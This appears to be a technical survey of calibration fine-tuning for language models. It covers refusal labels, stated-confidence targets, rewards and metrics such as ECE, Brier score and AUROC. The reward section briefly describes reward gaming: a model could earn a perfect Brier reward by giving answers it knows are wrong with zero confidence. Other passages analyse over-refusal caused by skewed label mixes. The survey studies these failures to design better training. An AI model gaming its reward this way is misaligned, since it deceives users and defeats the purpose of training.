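# Calibration fine-tuning of language models with refusal labels, uncertainty labels and sequence likelihoods

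## Confidence, correctness and how they are compared

Calibration fine-tuning is further training meant to match a language model's confidence to how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right. The models behind chatbots write equally fluent text whether the answer is true or false, so a user who cannot check an answer has little except the model's confidence to judge it by. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two models that are each right 90% of the time. The more useful model is less confident in the 10% of answers it gets wrong. They also found no calibration results in the technical reports or model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

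### Token probabilities and the stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole output $y$ in reply to a prompt $x$, its sequence likelihood, is the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens:

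$$p(y\mid x)=p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_T$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the $t$-th token given the prompt and all the tokens before it, or $p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ in full.

If an output's three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the output has probability 0.36, their product. Each factor is at most one, so long outputs tend to score lower than short ones. To compare outputs of different lengths, researchers often take the $T$-th root of the product, where $T$ is the number of tokens (here the result is 0.71).

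Training usually runs in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same objective but applies it to pairs of prompts and target responses, so that it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

This expression has no term for truth. SFT makes the target response more probable after its prompt, whether the target is "I don't know" or a fact the model never learned.

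In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses instead of training on a fixed target response. A reward function scores them, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists three sources of reward, which are a model fitted to human preferences, a rule such as a match with the reference answer, and a second language model acting as judge. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

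A model's calibration depends partly on its training objective. Pretraining and SFT both minimise the negative logarithm of the probability given to the target, and in expectation this loss is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues from this that both should produce calibrated models, provided the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts to write. If a model puts 70% of its probability on its top answer for a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them, shifting some probability away from that answer would lower the loss, and training should find such a simple improvement. This argument does not cover DPO or reinforcement learning for reward. In the paper's comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the pretrained and SFT versions were better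 calibrated than the version further trained with DPO.

All of that comes from a single line of research, and the theory assumes that test questions resemble the training data. A loss that rewards accurate probabilities in expectation can also produce bad ones when the dataset is finite. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports that once an image classifier gets nearly all its training examples right, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence, which makes it overconfident on new examples.

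### Where to read a model's confidence

The first measure of a model's confidence is the probability of its output. This is available for every answer without asking the model for it, but it applies to a specific string of words, and many strings can express the same meaning. Asked for the capital of France, a model may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", so each string has a modest probability even though the model hardly ever names another city. Nakkiran and colleagues address this by sampling 50 responses, grouping them by meaning and using the largest group's share as the confidence.

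A model can also state its confidence in words or numbers, such as "fairly confident" or a percentage. This stated confidence is made of tokens like the rest of the output and has no built-in link to the probability of the answer. Finally, a model can show confidence through its choice to answer or refuse. Refusal here means declining for lack of knowledge, as distinct from a safety refusal, where a model declines a harmful request, which is a different behaviour with different training data.

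These signals often disagree. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured stated confidence and token-probability confidence on the same answers to MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token-probability confidence. On easier tests the two signals were about equally well calibrated, and sometimes stated confidence did better.

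*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares stated confidence with refusal. Five small Qwen2.5 models rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and, separately, decided whether to answer or pass. A right answer scored one point, a wrong one minus two and a pass zero, so answering had a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeded two thirds. The models stated confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses, but passed on 26.8% of those same questions. None of the models had special training in confidence, which calibration fine-tuning aims to provide.

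Three families of fine-tuning act on these signals:

- Refusal-aware tuning is SFT on data in which the questions a model gets wrong carry the label "I don't know" or "I am unsure".
- Training for stated confidence teaches a model to write, next to its answer, a probability or phrase that fits its chance of being right.
- Sequence-likelihood calibration (SLiC) reorders the probabilities of whole outputs so that better outputs become more likely than worse ones.

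The name "sequence likelihood calibration" (SLiC) can mislead newcomers. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes SLiC as a way of fitting a model to reference texts or human preferences, through losses that compare pairs of outputs. This need not make the model's confidence match its accuracy, because a model can rank its outputs perfectly by quality and still be right on far fewer than 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7.

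### Calibration and discrimination

Measuring calibration requires two numbers for each answer $i$, a confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1 and a correctness label $z_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Short factual answers are labelled by matching them to a reference answer, code by running unit tests, and mathematics by checking the final result. There is no agreed way to label free-form writing. Automatic grading can also be wrong. When Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 graded outputs, they found five errors, all correct mathematical answers marked wrong because of their formatting. Such errors make a model look more overconfident than it is.

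Perfect calibration means $\Pr(z=1\mid c)=c$ at every level of confidence, so about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, stress that calibration describes groups of answers and implies nothing about any single answer.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

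$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-z_i)^2$$

If the model's true chance of being right is $p$ and it reports $c$, the expected penalty is $(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$, which is smallest at $c=p$. Unlike ECE, this penalty is therefore a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score.

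Neither formula isolates discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure for that is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of bets won, with a tie counted as half a win:

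$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(c^{+}>c^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+}=c^{-})$$

Here $c^{+}$ is the confidence in the right answer and $c^{-}$ is the confidence in the wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

Suppose two models each give ten answers, six of them right. The first model gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. All ten answers fall into one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.6, so the ECE is zero. But the AUROC is 0.5, because all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties. The second model gives a confidence of 0.9 to each right answer and 0.8 to each wrong one.

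| Confidence on the six right answers | Confidence on the four wrong answers | ECE (ten bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.262 | 1 |

The constant model has a better ECE and a slightly better Brier score, although its confidence doesn't help a user tell good answers from bad. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this a way to cheat calibration. The second model is badly overconfident, but a rule fitted on other answers can easily correct this by mapping 0.9 to a higher number and 0.8 to a much lower one. No such rule can make the constant model's confidence separate good answers from bad, because that confidence is the same for every answer.

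ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin, the second model's ECE falls from 0.38 to 0.26, because its overconfidence on wrong answers partly cancels its underconfidence on right ones. Some papers, such as *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), compare accuracy with the midpoint of each bin instead of the average confidence in it, which gives the constant model an ECE of 0.05. ECE values from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same binning method.

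The Brier score mixes both properties, and an old result from weather forecasting separates them. Up to small effects of binning,

$$\mathrm{BS}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

where reliability is the calibration error (in squares, so lower is better), resolution measures how far accuracy differs between levels of confidence, and uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. The constant model scores $0-0+0.24$ and the overconfident one $0.262-0.24+0.24$. A better Brier score after fine-tuning may thus come from better ranking, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns against crediting it to calibration alone.

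Real models come close to the constant case. Ghosh and colleagues took 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, and compared stated confidence, converted into calibrated probabilities, with the agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had the lower ECE (0.033 against 0.068), so a comparison using only ECE would favor it, but it was less informative, with half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score (0.171 against 0.147). It stayed close to the overall rate of right answers, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and task it never rose above 0.5.

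### Coverage and risk

A model that may refuse needs another pair of measures. Let $A$ be the set of questions it answers out of $N$. Coverage is the share it answers, and risk is the share of wrong answers among those:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|A|}{N},\qquad \text{risk}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}(1-z_i)$$

A model can use any confidence score to decide when to refuse, answering if $c_i$ reaches a threshold and declining otherwise. Raising the threshold normally lowers coverage and, if the score separates correct from incorrect answers, also lowers risk. Plotting risk against coverage for all thresholds gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. It is the average risk of the top $k$ most confident answers, taken over every $k$ from 1 to $N$.

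Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) note in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that only the ranking of confidence scores matters here. At a threshold of 0.85, the overconfident model in the example answers six of the ten questions, all correctly. The constant model can only answer all ten, at a risk of 40%, or none. Although the constant model is perfectly calibrated, it is much worse at choosing which questions to refuse. Its area under the risk-coverage curve is 0.4 on average if ties are broken at random, compared with 0.11 for the overconfident model.

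Comparisons go wrong when coverage differs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. On 10,000 questions:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 500 | 8,000 |
| Right answers | 495 | 7,200 |
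| Wrong answers | 5 | 800 |
| Right answers as a share of all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 0.05% | 8% |

The first model looks 160 times better when we count wrong answers, and the second looks about 15 times better when we count right ones. Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing what to refuse, because the second might also be right 99% of the time on its 500 most confident answers. Accuracy over all questions treats a refusal as a wrong answer, while the rate of wrong answers treats it as a right one. A model could therefore lower its rate of wrong answers by refusing questions at random. Accuracy on answered questions alone avoids counting refusals as right or wrong, but it doesn't measure how many questions the model refused, including those it would have answered correctly (over-refusal).

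Zhang and colleagues therefore compare methods at matched coverage. A model with refusal-aware tuning usually has one fixed rate of answering, so it is a single point on the plot, whereas a confidence score with an adjustable threshold gives a curve. They set the threshold so that both methods answer the same share of questions, then compare the risks. Lower risk at that point can still come from better answers as well as better refusals. In their reinforcement learning experiments, it came mainly from better answers.

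## Theory of refusal labels, confidence targets and rewards

Let $p$ be the probability that a model answers a question correctly. Training cannot use $p$ directly as a target, because each answer is only right or wrong. What the model learns about $p$ depends on how the training method converts these outcomes into targets to imitate or rewards to maximise.

### What refusal labels teach

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every training question once. They added "I am sure" after the reference answer if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on this text with cross-entropy, the usual SFT loss.

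Suppose the one answer is a random sample, so the label is "sure" with probability $p$. If the fine-tuned model gives "sure" the probability $s$, its expected loss is

$$L(s)=-p\log s-(1-p)\log(1-s)$$

The slope of this loss, $-p/s+(1-p)/(1-s)$, is zero only at $s=p$. For a question with $p=0.7$, the best probability of "sure" is therefore 0.7, even though each label is binary. Each question has only one label in the data, so in practice the estimate comes from averaging the labels of questions that the model represents similarly.

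In this design, the text before "I am sure" or "I am unsure" is always the reference answer, so the training data never contain a wrong answer followed by "unsure". This limits what $s$ can mean. The labels train the model to identify questions it tends to get wrong, but do not directly train it to recognise a wrong answer. At test time, the text before the label is the model's own answer, which may be wrong.

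Other methods sample several answers to each question and compare the share of right answers with a threshold. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the general recipe. The original answer is kept if the share reaches the threshold and is otherwise replaced with "I don't know". If the measured share equalled $p$ exactly, the label for each question would be fixed, and the best $s$ would be 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. With a threshold of 0.5, questions with $p=0.55$ and $p=0.95$ would then get the same target. Zhu and colleagues draw ten samples for open-ended questions, so the measured share is still somewhat noisy, and the target rises gradually around the threshold instead of jumping from 0 to 1. The table gives the probability of an "answer" label when the threshold is 0.5.

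| True $p$ | Label from one answer | Label from ten answers | Label from exact $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1 |

Drawing more samples makes each label more reliable, but the labels as a whole then contain less information about $p$. With ten samples, raising $p$ from 0.8 to 0.95 changes fewer than one label in a hundred.

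The variant R-Tuning-U chooses its labels without reference answers. It samples ten answers per question, computes the entropy of their frequencies (zero if all ten agree, higher if they vary) and marks the half of the questions with the highest entropy as "unsure". If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy is zero and the question is labeled "sure". Half of the questions are also marked "unsure" no matter how easy or hard the dataset is. The labels therefore measure consistency, which matches $p$ only to the extent that consistent answers tend to be right.

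Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, turns any of these probabilities into a yes-or-no choice. With $s=p$, the model outputs "sure" for every question with $p$ above 0.5 and "unsure" for the rest, so a user cannot tell a $p$ of 0.51 from one of 0.99. Zhang and colleagues avoid this loss of information when they evaluate R-Tuning, because their confidence score combines the probabilities of the phrase and the answer.

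When "I don't know" replaces the answer, the boundary between answering and refusing can also move away from one half. Suppose a model gives the refusal a probability of 0.4 and gives 0.2 to each of three answers that start with different tokens. Greedy decoding picks the refusal because it is more likely than any single answer, even though the answers have a total probability of 0.6.

### How the label mix moves the boundary

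The proportion of refusals in the training data matters as much as the rule that assigns them. Let $u$ be the refusal probability that a model would learn for some question from data in their natural proportions. If the trainer makes refusals $k$ times as common relative to answered questions, the odds of refusing rise by the same factor:

$$\frac{u'}{1-u'}=k\,\frac{u}{1-u}\qquad\text{so}\qquad u'=\frac{ku}{1+(k-1)u}$$

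If half the questions in a dataset are known and half are unknown, a model trained on these natural proportions learns to refuse with probability 0.5 when a question gives no clue about which half it belongs to. If the trainer instead uses one known question for every four refusals, $k$ is 4 and the refusal probability rises to $2/2.5=0.8$. Greedy decoding then refuses whenever the natural $u$ exceeds 0.2. With labels from one sampled answer, $u=1-p$, so the model answers only if its chance of being right is above 0.8.

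Zhu and colleagues used this 1:4 ratio for all their refusal-tuned models, together with greedy decoding. Before tuning, Llama 3 8B correctly answered about two thirds of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its natural ratio was therefore about two known questions to one unknown, which makes $k$ about 8 and moves the boundary to a refusal probability of one ninth. That figure is rough because their own method also selects questions by how certain the model is. Still, the ratio alone would cause some over-refusal, even with perfect labels.

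Because $u'$ increases with $u$, changing the mix doesn't change how questions are ranked, so it harms calibration but not discrimination. Anyone who can read the refusal probability can undo the shift (in the example, by refusing only when that probability is above 0.8), but a user who sees only the greedy output can't.

### Targets for stated confidence

A model that writes a number can in principle express $p$ itself. The expected Brier penalty for stating confidence $c$, with $z$ again the correctness label, works out as

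$$\mathbb{E}[(c-z)^2]=p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=c^2-2pc+p=p(1-p)+(c-p)^2$$

Only the second term depends on $c$, which is why the Brier score is a proper scoring rule.

If the model samples its confidence, the second term becomes the average squared error over the confidences it samples. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this to calculate the penalty for a common habit of reasoning models, which is to write a few high numbers almost regardless of the question. A model that never states less than 0.9 incurs an extra penalty of at least $(0.9-0.4)^2=0.25$ on a question with $p=0.4$.

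To train on this penalty, one has to apply it to tokens. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, take the probabilities $q_0,\dots,q_{100}$ that a model gives to the numbers from 0 to 100 and average the penalty over them:

$$\ell(q,z)=\sum_{i=0}^{100}q_i\left(z-\tfrac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Its expected value is $p(1-p)+\sum_i q_i(i/100-p)^2$, by the decomposition above. The sum is a weighted average of squared distances from $p$, so it is smallest when all the weight lies on the value of $i/100$ nearest $p$. If $p$ is 0.667, the best model always writes 67. This training needs only a right-or-wrong label for each answer and no separate estimate of $p$.

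Ordinary cross-entropy on the same tokens is instead lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of the targets, for the same reason that $s=p$ was best for "sure". If the target is 100 after a right answer and 0 after a wrong one, and the model cannot tell the two cases apart, the best model for $p=0.7$ gives 100 a probability of 0.7 and 0 a probability of 0.3. Greedy decoding then always outputs 100, so the model never states the correct confidence of 70, even though that is the mean of its distribution.

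CalibSFT, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, builds softer targets from repeated samples. It is a round of SFT that prepares a model for reinforcement learning. For each question the base model produces $n$ responses, of which a share $q_x$ is right, and response $i$ gets the target

$$c_i^*=\lambda q_x+(1-\lambda)z_i$$

The default settings are $n=50$ and $\lambda=0.5$. If 30 of 50 responses are right, then $q_x=0.6$. The right responses get the target $0.5\times0.6+0.5\times1=0.8$ and the wrong ones get $0.5\times0.6=0.3$. The mean target is $0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.3=0.6$, which equals the success rate.

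The proof that these targets are sound has two steps. Both $q_x$ and $z_i$ equal $p$ on average, so their mixture does too, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Wang and colleagues then extend a proper scoring rule to a fractional target $t$ by weighting its two outcomes:

$$\ell(c,t)=t\,\ell(c,1)+(1-t)\,\ell(c,0)$$

This loss is linear in $t$, so its expected value depends only on the mean of the targets. The mixed targets therefore give every confidence $c$ the same expected loss as the raw labels, and $c=p$ is still the unique best report under a strictly proper scoring rule.

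The mixed targets are less noisy than raw right-or-wrong labels. With the default settings, they have about 27% of the variance, while the targets for right and wrong responses to the same question still differ by 0.5. However, they are biased for individual responses. Suppose the model gets a question right 60% of the time, but one response contains a visible mistake that leaves it only a 10% chance of being right. The average target for such a response is $0.51\times0.1+0.49\times0.6$, or about 0.35, well above the true probability of 0.1.

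The proof does not cover two parts of the actual training. CalibSFT trains with cross-entropy on the confidence tokens, so for the example question it teaches a distribution that puts 60% on 0.8 and 40% on 0.3. If the model can distinguish its right responses from its wrong ones, it writes 0.8 on the right ones and 0.3 on the wrong ones, and its Brier score is 0.06. If it cannot, greedy decoding outputs 0.8 every time and the score is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.24 from always writing 0.6.

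Because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1, CalibSFT also rebalances the data by drawing the same number of responses for each target value. This changes the label mix much as a 1:4 ratio does for refusals. If the example question kept as many targets of 0.3 as of 0.8, their mean would fall from 0.6 to 0.55. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that balancing departs from the proof's conditions and test its effect experimentally.

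### Rewards and the answering threshold

A reward sets the price of refusing explicitly. Let a right answer earn $+1$, a refusal $r$ and a wrong answer $-1$. Answering earns $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ on average, so it beats refusing when

$$p>\frac{1+r}{2}$$

The threshold is 0.5 when the reward for refusing is $r=0$, 0.75 when $r=0.5$, and 0.8 when $r=0.6$. The 1:4 label mix also produced a boundary of 0.8, although nobody chose it as a policy. Whether trained models follow the threshold has to be tested empirically.

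Such a reward teaches a model only whether to refuse. A model that refuses with probability $a$ earns $ar+(1-a)(2p-1)$ on average, which is linear in $a$, so the best value of $a$ is 0 or 1 except exactly at the threshold. A fully trained model therefore gives no indication of whether $p$ was just above the threshold or far above it. With cross-entropy training on single-sample labels, however, $p$ can be read from the token probabilities.

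A reward on stated confidence can preserve $p$, but it needs some care. If the model earned only $-(c-z)^2$, its best expected reward would be $-p(1-p)$, which is zero at $p=1$ and also at $p=0$. It could score perfectly by giving answers it knows to be wrong and stating zero confidence. A method called RLCR, one of the baselines for CalibSFT, adds a point for being right. The expected reward is then

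$$p-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2=p^2-(c-p)^2$$

This is highest at $c=p$, and at that point it rises with $p$, so accuracy and honest confidence no longer compete.

Another way to recover graded confidence from refusals is to vary the penalty for errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error, with one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know". Answering then has a higher expected score than declining exactly when the model's confidence $p$ exceeds $t$. The penalties for targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 are 1, 3 and 9 (the preprint misprints the second as 2). If a model answers a question at targets of 0.5 and 0.75 but declines at 0.9, its behaviour implies that $p$ is between 0.75 and 0.9. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An auditor can check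 it by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets, without asking the model to state its confidence.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. On the scale from $+1$ to $-1$, a refusal then earns $r=-1$, the same as an error, so the answering threshold is zero. Kalai and colleagues prove in general form that guessing has a higher expected score than refusing under this scoring, however unsure the model is. As long as some plausible answer is right, at least one candidate has a positive chance of earning the point.

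They argue that this explains why models still state falsehoods confidently after training meant to stop it. Developers choose data, methods and models by benchmark scores, and this favours guessing, because a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded each answer as either right or wrong, and the tenth gives at most partial credit for expressing uncertainty. They think adding a few tests for false statements would change little while the main scores still penalise refusals.

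*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the choice of score changes which system looks better. Four models answered 4,326 short factual questions from SimpleQA, with and without a check. With the check, the model wrote two answers and refused if it judged that they disagreed. The first two columns of scores show plain accuracy. For the last two, each question included the scoring rule, which was equivalent to losing one point for an error.

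| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Score with penalty, no check | Score with penalty, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised its penalised score. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so refusing every question would have scored higher. They answered too often even when the question stated the penalty for an error.

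The experiment involved no training. It supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage refusals, but it cannot show how much of today's guessing comes from developers trying to raise those scores. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, which limits their remedy in practice.

### Why base models can be calibrated over meanings

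Pretraining uses no refusal labels or scores of this kind, and pretrained (base) models are often well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues study the confidence over meanings described earlier, which is the share of sampled answers that fall in the largest group. Their central theorem is that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment from a certain family would lower its cross-entropy loss.

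Each adjustment in that family looks at the model's confidence and then multiplies the probability of every string in the largest group by a common factor $e^{\tau}$, before rescaling so that all probabilities again add up to one. Consider the questions where the model's confidence is $k$ and its top answer is right a share $a$ of the time. The adjustment changes the average loss on them by

$$\log(1-k+ke^{\tau})-a\tau$$

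The slope of the loss at $\tau=0$ is $k-a$. If confidence equals accuracy, the slope is zero and no adjustment lowers the loss. The model in the earlier example is 70% confident and 60% accurate, so the slope is 0.1 and a negative $\tau$ lowers the loss. The best $\tau$ lowers confidence to 60% and reduces the loss by about 0.023 per question in natural-log units.

The theorem holds for any model, any way of grouping answers and any distribution of questions. To conclude that real base models are calibrated, Nakkiran and colleagues need two further links, which they support without proving in full:

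- Pretraining must leave no easily learned improvement unused. This has to hold on each kind of test question separately, since gains on trivia could otherwise hide losses on mathematics.
- The adjustments must be easy for the model to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as a final answer it must already change its first token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can do this if the model has access, at each step, to the probability that its answer will end up in the largest group. Their proof shows that such a circuit exists, and leaves open whether training finds it.

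Together, the two links lead to the condition already mentioned, that the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes one. It does not need to be able to identify the correct answer.

This condition also predicts where calibration fails. A model that reasons step by step through a mathematics problem usually cannot predict its answer before it starts. In more than 650 evaluations, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, while those that reasoned first were underconfident on mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right but appeared in only a weak majority of samples. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-on modules for Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of final answers from the question. The models whose modules predicted this distribution best were also the best calibrated. This supports the mechanism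 more directly than good calibration alone.

SFT uses the same loss, so the theory extends to refusal-aware tuning, but calibration here means agreement with the training targets. Once a trainer has replaced some answers with "I don't know", a refusal counts as a correct output for those questions, and a model can match the new targets perfectly whether or not they are true.

A second theoretical result seems at first to say that calibration is undesirable. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argued that a model which predicts text well should state some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Kalai and colleagues extend this to models that receive prompts and may refuse. They use the model as a classifier that calls a statement valid if its probability exceeds $1/|E|$, and test it on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. If $|V|$ and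 $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, then

$$\text{error rate}\geq 2\times\text{misclassification rate}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of its training text that lie above the probability threshold. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. Birthdays illustrate the bound because they follow no pattern and each has 364 possible wrong answers. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

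A model can escape this bound by answering "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in its training text, which makes $\delta$ large. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect models that avoid falsehoods to be "poorly calibrated". But $\delta$ measures agreement with the training text at a single threshold, so a model that refuses whenever it is unsure can have a large $\delta$ even if its confidence matches its accuracy.

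### What the proofs assume

All these results describe the minimum of an expected loss or the maximum of an expected reward. With finite data, the model can become overconfident, as Guo and colleagues found with image classifiers. If a large model memorises the one label it sees for each training question, its probability of "sure" goes to 0 or 1 on every one of those questions.

The derivations also treat $p$ as fixed, while fine-tuning changes what the model can answer. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well, then retested it on the MMLU questions it had mostly got wrong. The probability of the right answer rose on 69% of them. Refusal labels made before fine-tuning would still train the model to decline those questions.

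The theorem behind ConfTuner finds the best output for each question separately, but a model uses one set of weights for all questions, and with limited capacity it may be unable to give each one its best output. Suppose a model cannot distinguish questions with $p=0.9$ from equally common ones with $p=0.3$. Its best report under a proper scoring rule is 0.6 for both. It is then calibrated on average, but its confidence does not separate the two groups. The proofs therefore guarantee useful confidence only to the extent that the model has some internal signal of which answers are right.

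Finally, training has to reach the optimum. Wang and colleagues prove that this can be slow when a model learns stated confidence from rewards. If the model writes the number $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the gradient on that number's score before the softmax is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for writing $c_i$ and $J$ is the average reward over all numbers. For the Brier reward, the difference in brackets is at most 1 in size. A number that the model writes once in a thousand responses therefore gets a gradient of at most 0.001, even if it is exactly the right confidence. Supervised training avoids this bottleneck, because cross-entropy pushes up the score of a target number in proportion to $1-\pi_i$, which is largest for numbers the model hardly ever writes.

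## Experiments with refusal and "unsure" labels

The main experiments with refusal labels date from 2023 and 2024. They used models far weaker than today's, so their percentages are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still build on the designs and use them as baselines.

### R-Tuning

In R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues had the untuned model answer each training question once. After each reference answer, they added a fixed question about whether the model is sure of its answer, followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure". They then trained the model on these texts for one epoch, computing the loss only on the answer and the closing phrase.

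At test time, the tuned model writes its own answer. The software then appends the fixed prompt and the words "I am", and reads the probability of "sure". The confidence score is a weighted combination of this probability and the probability of the answer.

The experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B. The two main datasets were MMLU and ParaRel, a collection of short factual questions on topics such as a politician's country of citizenship. Zhang and colleagues split each dataset's subjects in half, using one half for training and an in-domain test and the other for an out-of-domain test. The baseline model was fine-tuned on the same questions and reference answers without the closing phrase, and its confidence score was the probability it assigned to its answer.

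The measure was average precision (AP). It sorts the answers from most to least confident, notes at each right answer the share of answers so far that are right, and averages these shares:

$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{n_{+}}\sum_{k:\,z_k=1}\mathrm{precision}(k)$$

Here $n_{+}$ is the number of right answers and $\mathrm{precision}(k)$ is the share of right answers among the $k$ most confident. If three answers, from most to least confident, are right, wrong and right, AP is $(1+2/3)/2$, or 83%. Only the order matters, so halving every confidence leaves AP unchanged. AP measures discrimination, not calibration, although Zhang and colleagues cite their AP scores as evidence that R-Tuning is better calibrated. AP also depends on accuracy, because on a large test a random order gives an AP close to the share of right answers.

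| AP in % | 3B, R-Tuning | 3B, ordinary | 7B, R-Tuning | 7B, ordinary | 13B, R-Tuning | 13B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, in-domain | 93.23 | 92.89 | 93.64 | 93.32 | 94.44 | 94.00 |
| ParaRel, out-of-domain | 69.41 | 68.42 | 74.61 | 78.08 | 77.30 | 64.12 |
| MMLU, in-domain | 24.96 | 24.19 | 59.05 | 58.16 | 68.87 | 51.93 |
| MMLU, out-of-domain | 24.75 | 26.08 | 68.69 | 66.38 | 77.41 | 67.38 |

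R-Tuning scored higher than the ordinary baseline in ten of the twelve comparisons, but by more than 2.5 points in only three, all with the 13B model. In two of those three, the gap is partly due to the baseline doing worse at 13B than at 7B. R-Tuning's largest loss was 3.5 points, with LLaMA-7B on out-of-domain ParaRel. The 3B model performed at about chance level on MMLU's four-option questions, so neither method had much knowledge to rank.

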